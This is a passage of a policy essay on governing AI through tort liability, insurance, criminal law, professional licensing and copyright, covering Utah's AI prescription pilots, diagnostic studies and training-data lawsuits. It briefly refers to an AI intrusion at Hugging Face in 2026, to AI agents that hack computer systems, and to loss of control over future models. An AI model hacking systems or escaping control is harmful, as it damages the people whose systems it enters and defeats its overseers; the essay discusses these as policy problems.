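Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence covers. Weil notes that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask only whether an AI developer took the standard precautions, even if those aren't good enough. Ramakrishnan answers that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, however carefully the drug is made. He found no case in which an AI developer had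 argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Courts may well follow the drug cases, but a developer can't be sure of that when it decides whether to release a model.

Neither rule works well on a company that already expects to go bankrupt. For example, a developer with $100 billion that is about to lose a $150 billion lawsuit could rush out a new model with a 20 percent chance of earning $100 billion and an 80 percent chance of doing another $50 billion of harm. On average that gamble loses $20 billion, but the shareholders will keep $50 billion if it succeeds and get nothing otherwise, even if the company never takes the gamble. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. He thinks negligence weakens the temptation a little, because further recklessness would look bad to the jury in the first case. A government bailout would not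 remove the temptation, since the executives could still expect to lose money and status if the company failed.

A near-miss award could put a company in this position. If near misses were so rare that awards had to reach $20 billion, a court would bankrupt the $5 billion developer for a disaster that had not occurred. The developer might then take greater risks while it appealed.

### Reasons not to look

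Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products. A company that tests carefully can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. But a plaintiff's lawyer can use the same records to show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced this dilemma, but regulators can order them to test. AI developers face much weaker duties to test.

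Near-miss damages would probably make the problem worse. A memo from a developer's safety team estimating a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe would be the plaintiffs' best evidence for the $2 billion. The developer's lawyers would know that without such an estimate, the plaintiffs would have to rely on outside experts.

Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to penalize ignorance. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had never hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if they had not brought in outsiders, or if the company had skipped a precaution that a similar developer used. These penalties would help, but he doubts they would be enough, because a company may still prefer a small chance of a penalty to the certainty of creating evidence against itself.

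Weil replies that the same ignorance is a bigger problem for regulators, who must estimate a risk and decide how strict to be before any system has failed. A jury can examine a particular failure and hear experts from both sides. Weil adds that regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at getting companies to invent new ones, whereas a developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to keep looking for new precautions.

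This is a good argument against detailed rules for building a safe model, because nobody yet knows what those rules should be, but it is much weaker against requiring developers to investigate the risks. A regulator can require a company to test for catastrophic risk and share the results without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent or 2 percent. The jury's advantage also exists only after a system has visibly failed and someone has sued.

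Neither man rules out the other's approach. Ramakrishnan suggested in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he was describing rules set in advance as urgent. Weil would consider requiring official approval for models, as the FDA does for drugs, if warning shots turned out to be unlikely.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 suggests that warning shots happen, at least with current systems. But it also exposes a weakness in Weil's plan. Tort law rarely compensates anyone for an intrusion that damages nothing, so there is usually no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages. Legislatures would have to create a right to sue for near misses that hurt nobody. For the largest risks, then, a duty to investigate should come first, with punitive damages for near misses as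 a supplement.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear bargain

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required amount would rise as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. An insurer might be more cautious than an optimistic chief executive, and it would start charging for the risk as soon as the developer deployed the model. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to deploy. Weil admits that this requirement is partly a form of regulation before any harm occurs.

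It brings back much of the problem he wants to avoid, because an official would have to estimate the most harm each model could do. The insurer also has no financial reason to worry about losses above its policy limit. And a rule that applies only at deployment would not cover an accident during testing.

Nuclear power poses a similar danger, and since 1957 the US Price-Anderson Act has required plant owners to buy liability insurance while capping what they can owe after an accident. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and victims depend on Congress for further help.

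Weil reports that Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested in 2024 that the act might be a good model for AI, but he thinks it is a bad one. The bargain is attractive to people who expect regulators to do most of the prevention. Victims can count on a fund, the industry can survive an accident, and safety rules deal with the risks that the cap leaves uninsured. Weil answers that officials can write effective rules for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily powerful AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, and a cap would relieve them of it. He also blames the strict rules that accompanied the act for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy.

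The effect of a cap depends on how rich the developer is. A $16 billion cap would change nothing for a company with $5 billion, which couldn't pay more than that anyway. For Anthropic, it would cut the company's potential loss by more than 90%. Weil is therefore right that a cap would be a mistake for the richest developers. The shared fund is more promising, because a company that has to help pay for its competitors' accidents has a reason to care how safe those competitors are.

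### What insurers do with AI now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. American businesses usually buy a commercial general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Many insurers base these policies on standard wording from an organization called ISO, which now offers an optional exclusion for generative AI. Thousands of policies already include it (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a report for brokers who serve builders, counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. It found no replacement coverage from "admitted" insurers, which are licensed by state regulators.

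*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns that similar exclusions are spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients haven't checked whether theirs has one. But most insurers have not changed their wording. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which a policy that doesn't mention AI may lead to a dispute over whether it covers an AI accident. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty," and he wants insurers to take a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

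These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a contractor whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice, rather than the few companies that train frontier models. But if insurers won't cover a contractor's chatbot, they are unlikely to offer hundreds of billions of dollars of coverage for a rogue model at a price a startup could afford. A strict requirement to carry catastrophe insurance might therefore effectively ban all but the richest developers, who could self-insure.

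The government could share the losses, as it has for terrorism. Insurers began excluding terrorism after September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer the coverage but agreed to pay part of any very large loss. Doing the same for AI would make insurance available but weaken insurers' reason to supervise developers.

### The senators' push for criminal liability

A prison sentence can deter an executive whose company could never pay for a disaster. On September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agents that hack into computer systems. He argued that companies should be held responsible for agents they design recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that by the next day Hawley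 and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes its terms. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would act recklessly and cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

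Such a bill would fill a gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement legislators wrote for human offenders. He thought consumer protection and state tort law could already support civil cases, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

The words "should have known" matter most for Ramakrishnan's objection, because a developer could not escape liability by avoiding tests that a reasonable company would have run. But a safety team's report that a model could hack would still help a prosecutor, and employees might write less down if they feared prison. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

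Its prospects are uncertain. Several Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in the House in October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help bystanders, but developers still couldn't pay for the worst disasters.

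### Suing before the harm

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about asking a court to stop AI executives now, even if those executives say their technology could threaten humanity.

The first obstacle in federal court is *standing*, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face one that is concrete and imminent. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. Someone suing an AI developer would have better evidence, including the developer's own warnings. But a judge would probably still ask when the disaster would happen and why this plaintiff was in more danger than anyone else.

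Courts act early when the threat is specific, as in the stalking case against OpenAI, where the plaintiff could identify the man, the account and the danger to herself. Nobody can be that specific about the loss of control over a future model.

Legislatures can give a public official the right to sue sooner, as Pennsylvania's did for its medical board. A similar statute could let an attorney general or a safety agency ask a judge to halt the release of a dangerous model. The legislature would have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough, and the official would need a way to get that evidence from the company in time.

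## Can professional licensing govern AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers and therapists?

Professional licensing lets officials act before anyone is hurt, as Pennsylvania's medical board did against Character Technologies. But legislators designed licensing for people, who train for years, see one client at a time and can lose their livelihood.

CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, summarizes the case for extending licensing to AI in *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*. On this view, an AI system that weighs one person's circumstances and recommends what to do does more than supply information, so it should face accountability comparable to a professional's. Whether that is practical depends on which part of licensing is meant.

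### What a license consists of

The *entry test* checks knowledge. A doctor passes a series of exams early in a career, and boards assume that most of the knowledge will last. Software can take the same exams in minutes, but the result applies only to the version tested. Retraining may improve a model's cardiology and damage its pediatrics without the developer noticing, so the model would have to retake the exams after each significant update. Exams also cover only a sample of what a doctor needs to know. A person who can answer hard questions about kidneys can almost certainly answer easy ones, but AI abilities are more uneven, so a model's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle questions that weren't on the exam.

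A *scope of practice* is the set of tasks that a license allows. Most psychologists can't prescribe drugs, for example. Such limits work well for narrow software, because programmers can build them in, but poorly for a general-purpose chatbot, which will discuss almost anything.

In supervised training, a beginner works under someone who can step in. One supervisor can follow a trainee who sees 20 patients a day, but not a system that sees 20,000, so people supervising software tend to end up checking only a sample of its work.

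Licensing boards discipline professionals partly by threatening their careers. For software, a board would have to threaten the company's permission to operate instead. Suspending a system would stop every copy at once, but it would also cut off every patient who relied on it, so a board might hesitate.

The *duty of loyalty* requires professionals to put the client's interests ahead of their own, keep the client's secrets and disclose conflicts of interest. With a chatbot, the company has the conflict. It may earn more if the chatbot recommends a sponsor's drug or keeps a lonely user talking, so the duty has to bind the company too.

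People who want to apply these parts to AI disagree about whether the license should stay with the human professional who uses AI or go to the AI system or the engineers who build it.

### Holding the professional responsible

Courts have held lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He relied on an existing rule, under which lawyers who sign a filing in federal court vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The American Bar Association also relied on existing rules in 2024, when it explained how lawyers' duties of competence, confidentiality and candor apply to generative AI.

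Some penalties have since become harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, after concluding that fines weren't deterring lawyers enough. Fabrications have continued, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,000 court cases worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. That doesn't prove that discipline fails, since nobody can count the lawyers who now check their citations because they have read about these cases. But many of the entries involve people representing themselves, whom a bar can't discipline because they have no license.

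Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone can look up a case and the opposing lawyer has good reason to. But a doctor checking an AI system's diagnosis may have to repeat much of the work, and one who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day may be formally responsible for them without having time to check them.

Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, shows that that responsibility can become mostly nominal. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even in later phases, when the AI makes the decision alone. The company has accepted liability for itself and its physicians, and says its malpractice policy covers the AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't settled whether such a company bears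 the responsibility a signing doctor normally would.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has come close to licensing the AI itself. In a one-year pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It serves only adults and can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. It works from photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from preapproved treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

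The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between the office and its partners that temporarily waives certain state rules. The state's licensing division is a party and must sign any change to the company's methods or safety protocols. Nolla may not sell patients' data, show them unlabeled advertisements or use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. These terms hold a company to a good part of the duty of loyalty. The provisions for discipline are weaker, because the clause that preserves the right of injured patients and most of the state government to seek legal remedies leaves out the licensing division, which would normally discipline a doctor. The state's main sanction is to end the agreement or decline to renew it.

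Nolla's AI gains independence in stages, much as a doctor does during residency, the years of supervised work after medical school.

| Stage | Nolla's AI | Closest equivalent for a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | A supervisor checks a new resident's plan before treatment |
| Review afterward | The AI prescribes alone up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | A supervisor reviews a senior resident's cases after treatment |
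| Samples | A physician reviews a sample each week | A hospital periodically reviews a qualified doctor's cases |

Residency lasts at least three years, during which a resident sees thousands of patients with many different conditions. Supervisors also watch how residents reason and when they ask for help, and they can hold back someone who has seen plenty of patients but isn't ready. Nolla's AI has one narrow job, so asking for fewer cases is reasonable.

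Those cases still reveal little about rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500. A doctor prone to the same mistake might harm a few people in a career, but a system with a million patients would harm 1,000.

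That risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes will cause a rash or a wasted month, but the same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners. The number of supervised cases should therefore rise with the harm a mistake could do and the number of patients the system will serve. Reviewers would also find more of the rare mistakes if they chose unusual patients instead of sampling at random.

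Doctronic's earlier pilot covers 191 common drugs. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and counting approval by either raised agreement to 97 percent. The second physician saw only the disagreements, so that review could only raise the figure. For about 30 in every 1,000 recommended renewals, neither physician was ready to approve on the information the AI had gathered.

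These physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's own chief medical adviser is on the team overseeing its pilot. A medical resident's supervisors also have a conflict of interest, because hospitals need the resident's labor, but those supervisors don't usually work for a company whose future depends on the resident graduating.

The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who found almost a third of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the physicians would not have tested the tuned system. A sensible rule would return it to an earlier stage until it proved able to handle the cases it used to refer.

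The pilots also revealed a dispute about who is in charge. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, saying they had learned of it only after it was running. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), replying that a physician was still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and Nolla consulted the board before its launch. This is an improvement, but Utah should have learned its doctors' views sooner.

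### What a diagnostic score can show

The best AI systems would have little trouble passing doctors' exams. The strongest recent evidence is a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the researchers turned 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI began with a few facts, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate AI supplied the answers from the records, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

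MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On the more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and they scored 47 percent. Physicians without references scored 22 percent on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

The simulation was easier than a clinic in some ways. Real patients may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or misunderstand a question, but the AI playing the patient answered from a written file. When the file lacked a test result, that AI made up a plausible one, according to an earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). All the journal patients were ill, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The emergency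 cases are more ordinary, but they come from hospital admissions, so healthy people are presumably still rare among them. The comparison also left out the specialists to whom generalists would refer many of the hard cases. The study did not measure whether patients recovered.

Another study in Science, from April 2026, comes closer to practice because it used the records of real emergency patients. Researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model each patient's records as they stood at three points, from arrival to admission. The model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same information, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model still worked from text that nurses and doctors had written after examining the patient. Microsoft plans a study in which real patients talk to MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, but it has not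 given a start date.

These studies are a good reason to start supervised trials quickly. They don't justify letting AI systems practice on exam results alone, which licensing boards have never allowed anyone to do. If even half of the 33-point gap on emergency cases remains in real hospitals, a rule that keeps such systems away from patients will leave many people with the wrong diagnosis.

### Federal rules for software that changes

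Medical device regulators have already worked on the problem of updates. The FDA traditionally reviewed a fixed version of a device, and a company that changed it significantly had to apply again. In 2022 Congress let companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* instead. The company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application.

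Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan could cover retraining on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. The company would have to submit a new application to extend the software's use to children. Licensing boards could borrow this method for narrow systems like Nolla's. The method is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because one round of training can change thousands of abilities and nobody can list them all beforehand.

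The FDA's authority also has gaps. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the agency issued looser guidance on this software and on wellness products. The 2016 exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. But the FDA looks mainly at the purpose for which a company offers a product, so a developer that says its chatbot isn't for diagnosis may avoid review even when people upload their X-rays to it.

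Utah's pilots raise the opposite question, because their purpose is openly medical. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA permission and whether federal law allows anything other than a licensed human to prescribe. A bill introduced in the House in 2025 would let AI prescribe if the state authorized it and the FDA cleared it. Congress should settle the point, because otherwise a company could follow every term of its agreement with Utah and still break federal law.

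### An oath for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes requiring engineers to hold a license to build commercial AI products. The engineering profession would develop technical standards for each field and discipline its own members. Doctors can refuse a hospital manager's order by pointing to their professional duties, and Sharma wants engineers to have the same independence from companies that profit by cutting corners. Her proposal would govern how AI is designed, before it reaches patients.

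Licensing AI engineers would be harder than licensing doctors, because medicine has a body of tested knowledge for an exam to cover and AI safety has much less. Responsibility is also harder to assign, since hundreds of people may work on one model, and the person who chose the training data may never meet the person who decided to release it. A US license wouldn't bind engineers in other countries, even though their models can reach American patients.

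The precedents from engineering aren't encouraging. The debate over licensing software engineers is decades old, as Schneier (2024) notes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Even in older branches of engineering, where signing the plans for a bridge requires a license, most states exempt people who design products such as toasters for a manufacturer.

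A voluntary pledge, like the "Hinton Oath" that TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* recommends, would be easier to introduce but would give no one the power to punish a breach. As with the bridge, a state could require one named, qualified person to sign the safety case for each medical AI product, and could penalize that person for signing carelessly. This more practical version of Sharma's idea would create some personal responsibility without requiring everyone who trains a model to hold a license.

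### When no professional is involved

Many people now get advice from a chatbot with no professional involved. The traditional response is to forbid *unauthorized practice*, meaning professional work by someone without a license. In law, this usually covers applying legal rules to a particular person's situation, as a chatbot does when a tenant asks how to fight an eviction.

States have struggled to keep such bans in place when the public likes the product. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, as unauthorized practice of law. The legislature promptly exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. The exemption helped people who couldn't afford a lawyer, but the required disclaimer doesn't make the advice correct.

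The FTC took a narrower approach with DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. In 2025 the agency finalized an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. This approach leaves honest products on the market. It also mostly avoids a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. A broad ban on legal or medical information from software would invite a First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court refused in 2018 to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

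States have been strictest about therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A Nevada law that took effect in July 2025 forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. It also bars licensed providers from using AI to treat patients directly.

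Both laws depend heavily on what a company calls its product. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a startup can call its chatbot a "wellness companion" and change little else. People may confide more in a general-purpose chatbot that never mentions therapy than in any product the laws cover. Yet a careful therapy tool that is described honestly faces a ban in Illinois. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms by an average of 51 percent among participants with depression. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a therapist. Researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot would be safe alone. It does suggest that a permanent ban would deprive some people of help. Utah's staged approval would suit such a product better than Illinois's ban.

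Since January 2026, California has had a more modest rule that prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Character.AI's "Doctor of psychiatry" would clearly break this rule. The state's existing licensing boards can enforce it.

### Who gains from a license?

Economists have long complained that licensing protects incumbents. Members of a profession usually dominate its licensing board, and they earn more when fewer competitors can enter. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent threatening letters to people who offered cheaper teeth whitening in shopping malls. In 2015 the Supreme Court held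 that such a board can violate antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

In their letter, the Utah board's members reasonably complained that the AI would act without enough clinical oversight, and the later figures partly support them. But doctors could lose business to cheap automated renewals, and companies have a financial interest as well. Officials should therefore listen to professionals about what could go wrong and leave the final decision to someone who doesn't compete with the applicant. Utah's arrangement does this, although it went too far at first by leaving the board out.

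The economic criticism is strongest where clients can judge the service themselves or mistakes do little harm, as with tooth whitening and mild acne. It is weaker where patients can't tell good advice from bad until it is too late, as when a wrong answer reassures someone with a blood clot. But PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to behavioral health care, and for them the realistic alternative to an AI system may be no care at all.

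Licensing AI could also protect large AI companies from competition, because they can pay for trials, physician reviewers and insurance more easily than startups can. States could limit this by publishing the test a system must pass, accepting results from other states and using independent reviewers that several companies pay for jointly. Requiring engineers to be licensed would probably protect established companies most, because it would restrict everyone who wants to build a product, even one that poses little danger.

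### Where professional work falls on the scale

Existing law suffices when a licensed professional uses AI and can realistically check its work. Courts needed no new statute to punish lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, and medical boards can discipline a doctor who approves the software's suggestions without checking them. For chatbots falsely presented as licensed, the boards mostly need investigators and larger penalties, though California's explicit ban on the practice makes cases easier to prove.

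AI that does professional work on its own needs a new rule that existing bodies can enforce. The rule should let regulators approve an AI for a defined task, such as treating mild acne, and withdraw approval if the evidence worsens. It should require independent review of early cases, with more cases reviewed for riskier work, and new tests after significant updates. Medical boards and the FDA already have most of the experience this requires, and approving an AI for one task is far simpler than having the government approve a whole frontier model.

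General-purpose chatbots will remain mostly outside that system, because people will keep asking them about chest pain whether or not anyone has approved the chatbots to answer. Licensing every such conversation would be unworkable. Legislatures can still give developers a few of a professional's duties once the developers know that many people rely on their product for personal medical, legal or psychological advice. Developers should then have to test the product for that use, report serious injuries and disclose when someone has paid for a recommendation. Consumer agencies and attorneys general could enforce these duties, with help from the professional boards on what counts as good advice.

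## Can copyright, privacy and consumer law govern where AI's data comes from?

Data provenance covers three problems, two of which existing institutions handle. Courts and privacy regulators handle disputes over the text and images that developers collect for training. Prosecutors and consumer agencies deal with the harm people do with AI-made images and recordings. No institution is clearly responsible for the third problem, which is data that makes a model dangerous, either because someone has tampered with the data or because it shows what makes a virus deadly.

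### Training and fair use in American courts

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market (Copyright Corner, *Fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update*, 2026). The first factor favors a *transformative* use, one that serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

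In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to chatbots. Both ruled that the training before them was fair use, but they disagreed about the competition that models create for authors. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well produces too many competing books. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought this was a poor comparison because a model can flood the market with books and schoolchildren can't. He ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of such harm. The lawyer Jenifer Wallis expects the disagreement to matter for the film studios that are suing the image generator Midjourney. Alsup's reasoning suggests that a company may train on films it has bought, while Chhabria's suggests that it may not.

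Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of millions of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* calls the settlement the year's biggest development in AI litigation. A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per book, or about $360 million to $72 billion in total. The settlement gives other developers a reason to buy books instead of pirating them. Alsup had ruled that a company may buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, and a used paperback costs a few dollars, far less than the $3,000 per book Anthropic agreed to pay.

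The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built an AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. On September 29, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The judge held that the copying was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

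Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) states the copyright owners' view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied *merger*, the rule that nobody can own a phrase when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Westlaw's editors do follow the judges' language closely, but the objection is weakened because the trial court counted only the 2,243 headnotes for which Ross's question closely resembled the headnote and differed from the opinion. The ruling is a clear warning to anyone who copies a product to train a model that will replace it. It gives less guidance on general-purpose chatbots, and the court pointed out that Ross's system generated no new text.

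The next important decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the combined lawsuits of The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties have asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US Justice Department supports OpenAI. It wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing text a model later produces (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*), and it argues that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Congress is better placed than a judge to weigh that second argument, because it concerns industrial policy.

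In music, at least, licensing is practical. Warner Music settled with the song generators Udio and Suno in November 2025. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025) reports that Warner's artists can choose whether to license their work to Udio, and that Suno agreed to replace its current models with licensed ones. Record companies own large catalogs and can negotiate for thousands of songs at once. But a blogger whose posts ended up in a training set has nobody to negotiate for her, and the few dollars at stake would not justify a lawsuit.

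Judges find the remaining cases hard. In October 2026 a California judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Anthropic's Claude might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November music publishers lost a claim over more than 20,000 songs but may amend it (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Courts are slow, but owners with valuable catalogs are using them. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits in November (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

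### Europe's exception for data mining

The European Union has a specific copyright exception instead of a general fair-use test. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read. Research organizations may mine a work even if its owner objects.

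In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court applied the exception to LAION, a German nonprofit that compiled a public list of billions of image links and captions. The ruling appears in *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a survey by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The photographer Robert Kneschke lost even though the website hosting his picture forbade automated copying. He hadn't shown that software could understand that notice in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Newer language models can read such a notice easily, so Kneschke's argument may succeed in cases about later copying.

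A Munich court reached a different result a month earlier. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics of well-known German songs. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" (translation by ChatGPT Is Eating the World). They also held that the mining exception doesn't cover such storage. In the same month, London's High Court ruled largely for Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, against the picture agency Getty Images. It held that a model that doesn't store pictures is not an illegal copy of them.

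The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and the London judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show that the model output the copied lyrics. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred questions about Google's chatbot and news articles to the EU's highest court, whose answers bind national courts. According to Copyhype (2026), the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 in March 2026 to adopt recommendations for more protection of creative work, but these aren't law.

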